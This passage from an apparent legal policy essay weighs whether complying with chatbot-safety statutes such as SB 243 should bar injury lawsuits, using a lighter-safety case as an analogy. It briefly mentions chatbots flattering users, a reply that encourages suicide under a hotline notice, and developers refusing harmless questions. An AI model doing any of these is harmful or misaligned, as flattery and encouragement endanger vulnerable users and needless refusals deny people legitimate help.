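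The European exemption is narrower still, because the company must prove that obeying the law caused the defect. If a statute required chatbots to end every conversation about suicide immediately, and an abrupt ending drove a teenager to self-harm, the developer could use the exemption. Sending every notice the law required would not be enough on its own.

The best argument for letting compliance bar a claim is that a regulator considers everyone affected, not just the one injured child a jury sees. CPSC had to consider adults who need to light a cigarette as well as toddlers who might start a fire, and it checked its answer with a test. A developer that could rely on a similar standard would have less reason to refuse harmless questions for fear of a lawsuit, and the same rule would apply in every court.

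But regulators are often late. When Jillian Calles died in 1998, no federal child-resistance standard covered the lighter that started the fire, and dozens of people had already died in fires that children started with such lighters. If compliance with federal rules had been a complete defence, Scripto-Tokai could have argued that it had broken none. Chatbots change much faster than lighters, and SB 243 does not address memory or flattery, which are central to the Raines' case. If complying with SB 243 barred other claims, a developer would have little legal reason to fix problems with either.

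Ignoring compliance would also be a mistake, because a jury deciding whether a company was careful should know that it passed a demanding test. Compliance should carry more weight if the statute addressed the danger that hurt the child and if someone measured the result. A developer that repeatedly passed an independent test using secret conversations could reasonably ask for a presumption like the one in Texas. Compliance with SB 243 should carry much less weight, because a company may be able to satisfy its suicide provisions by putting a hotline number at the top of a reply that goes on to encourage suicide.
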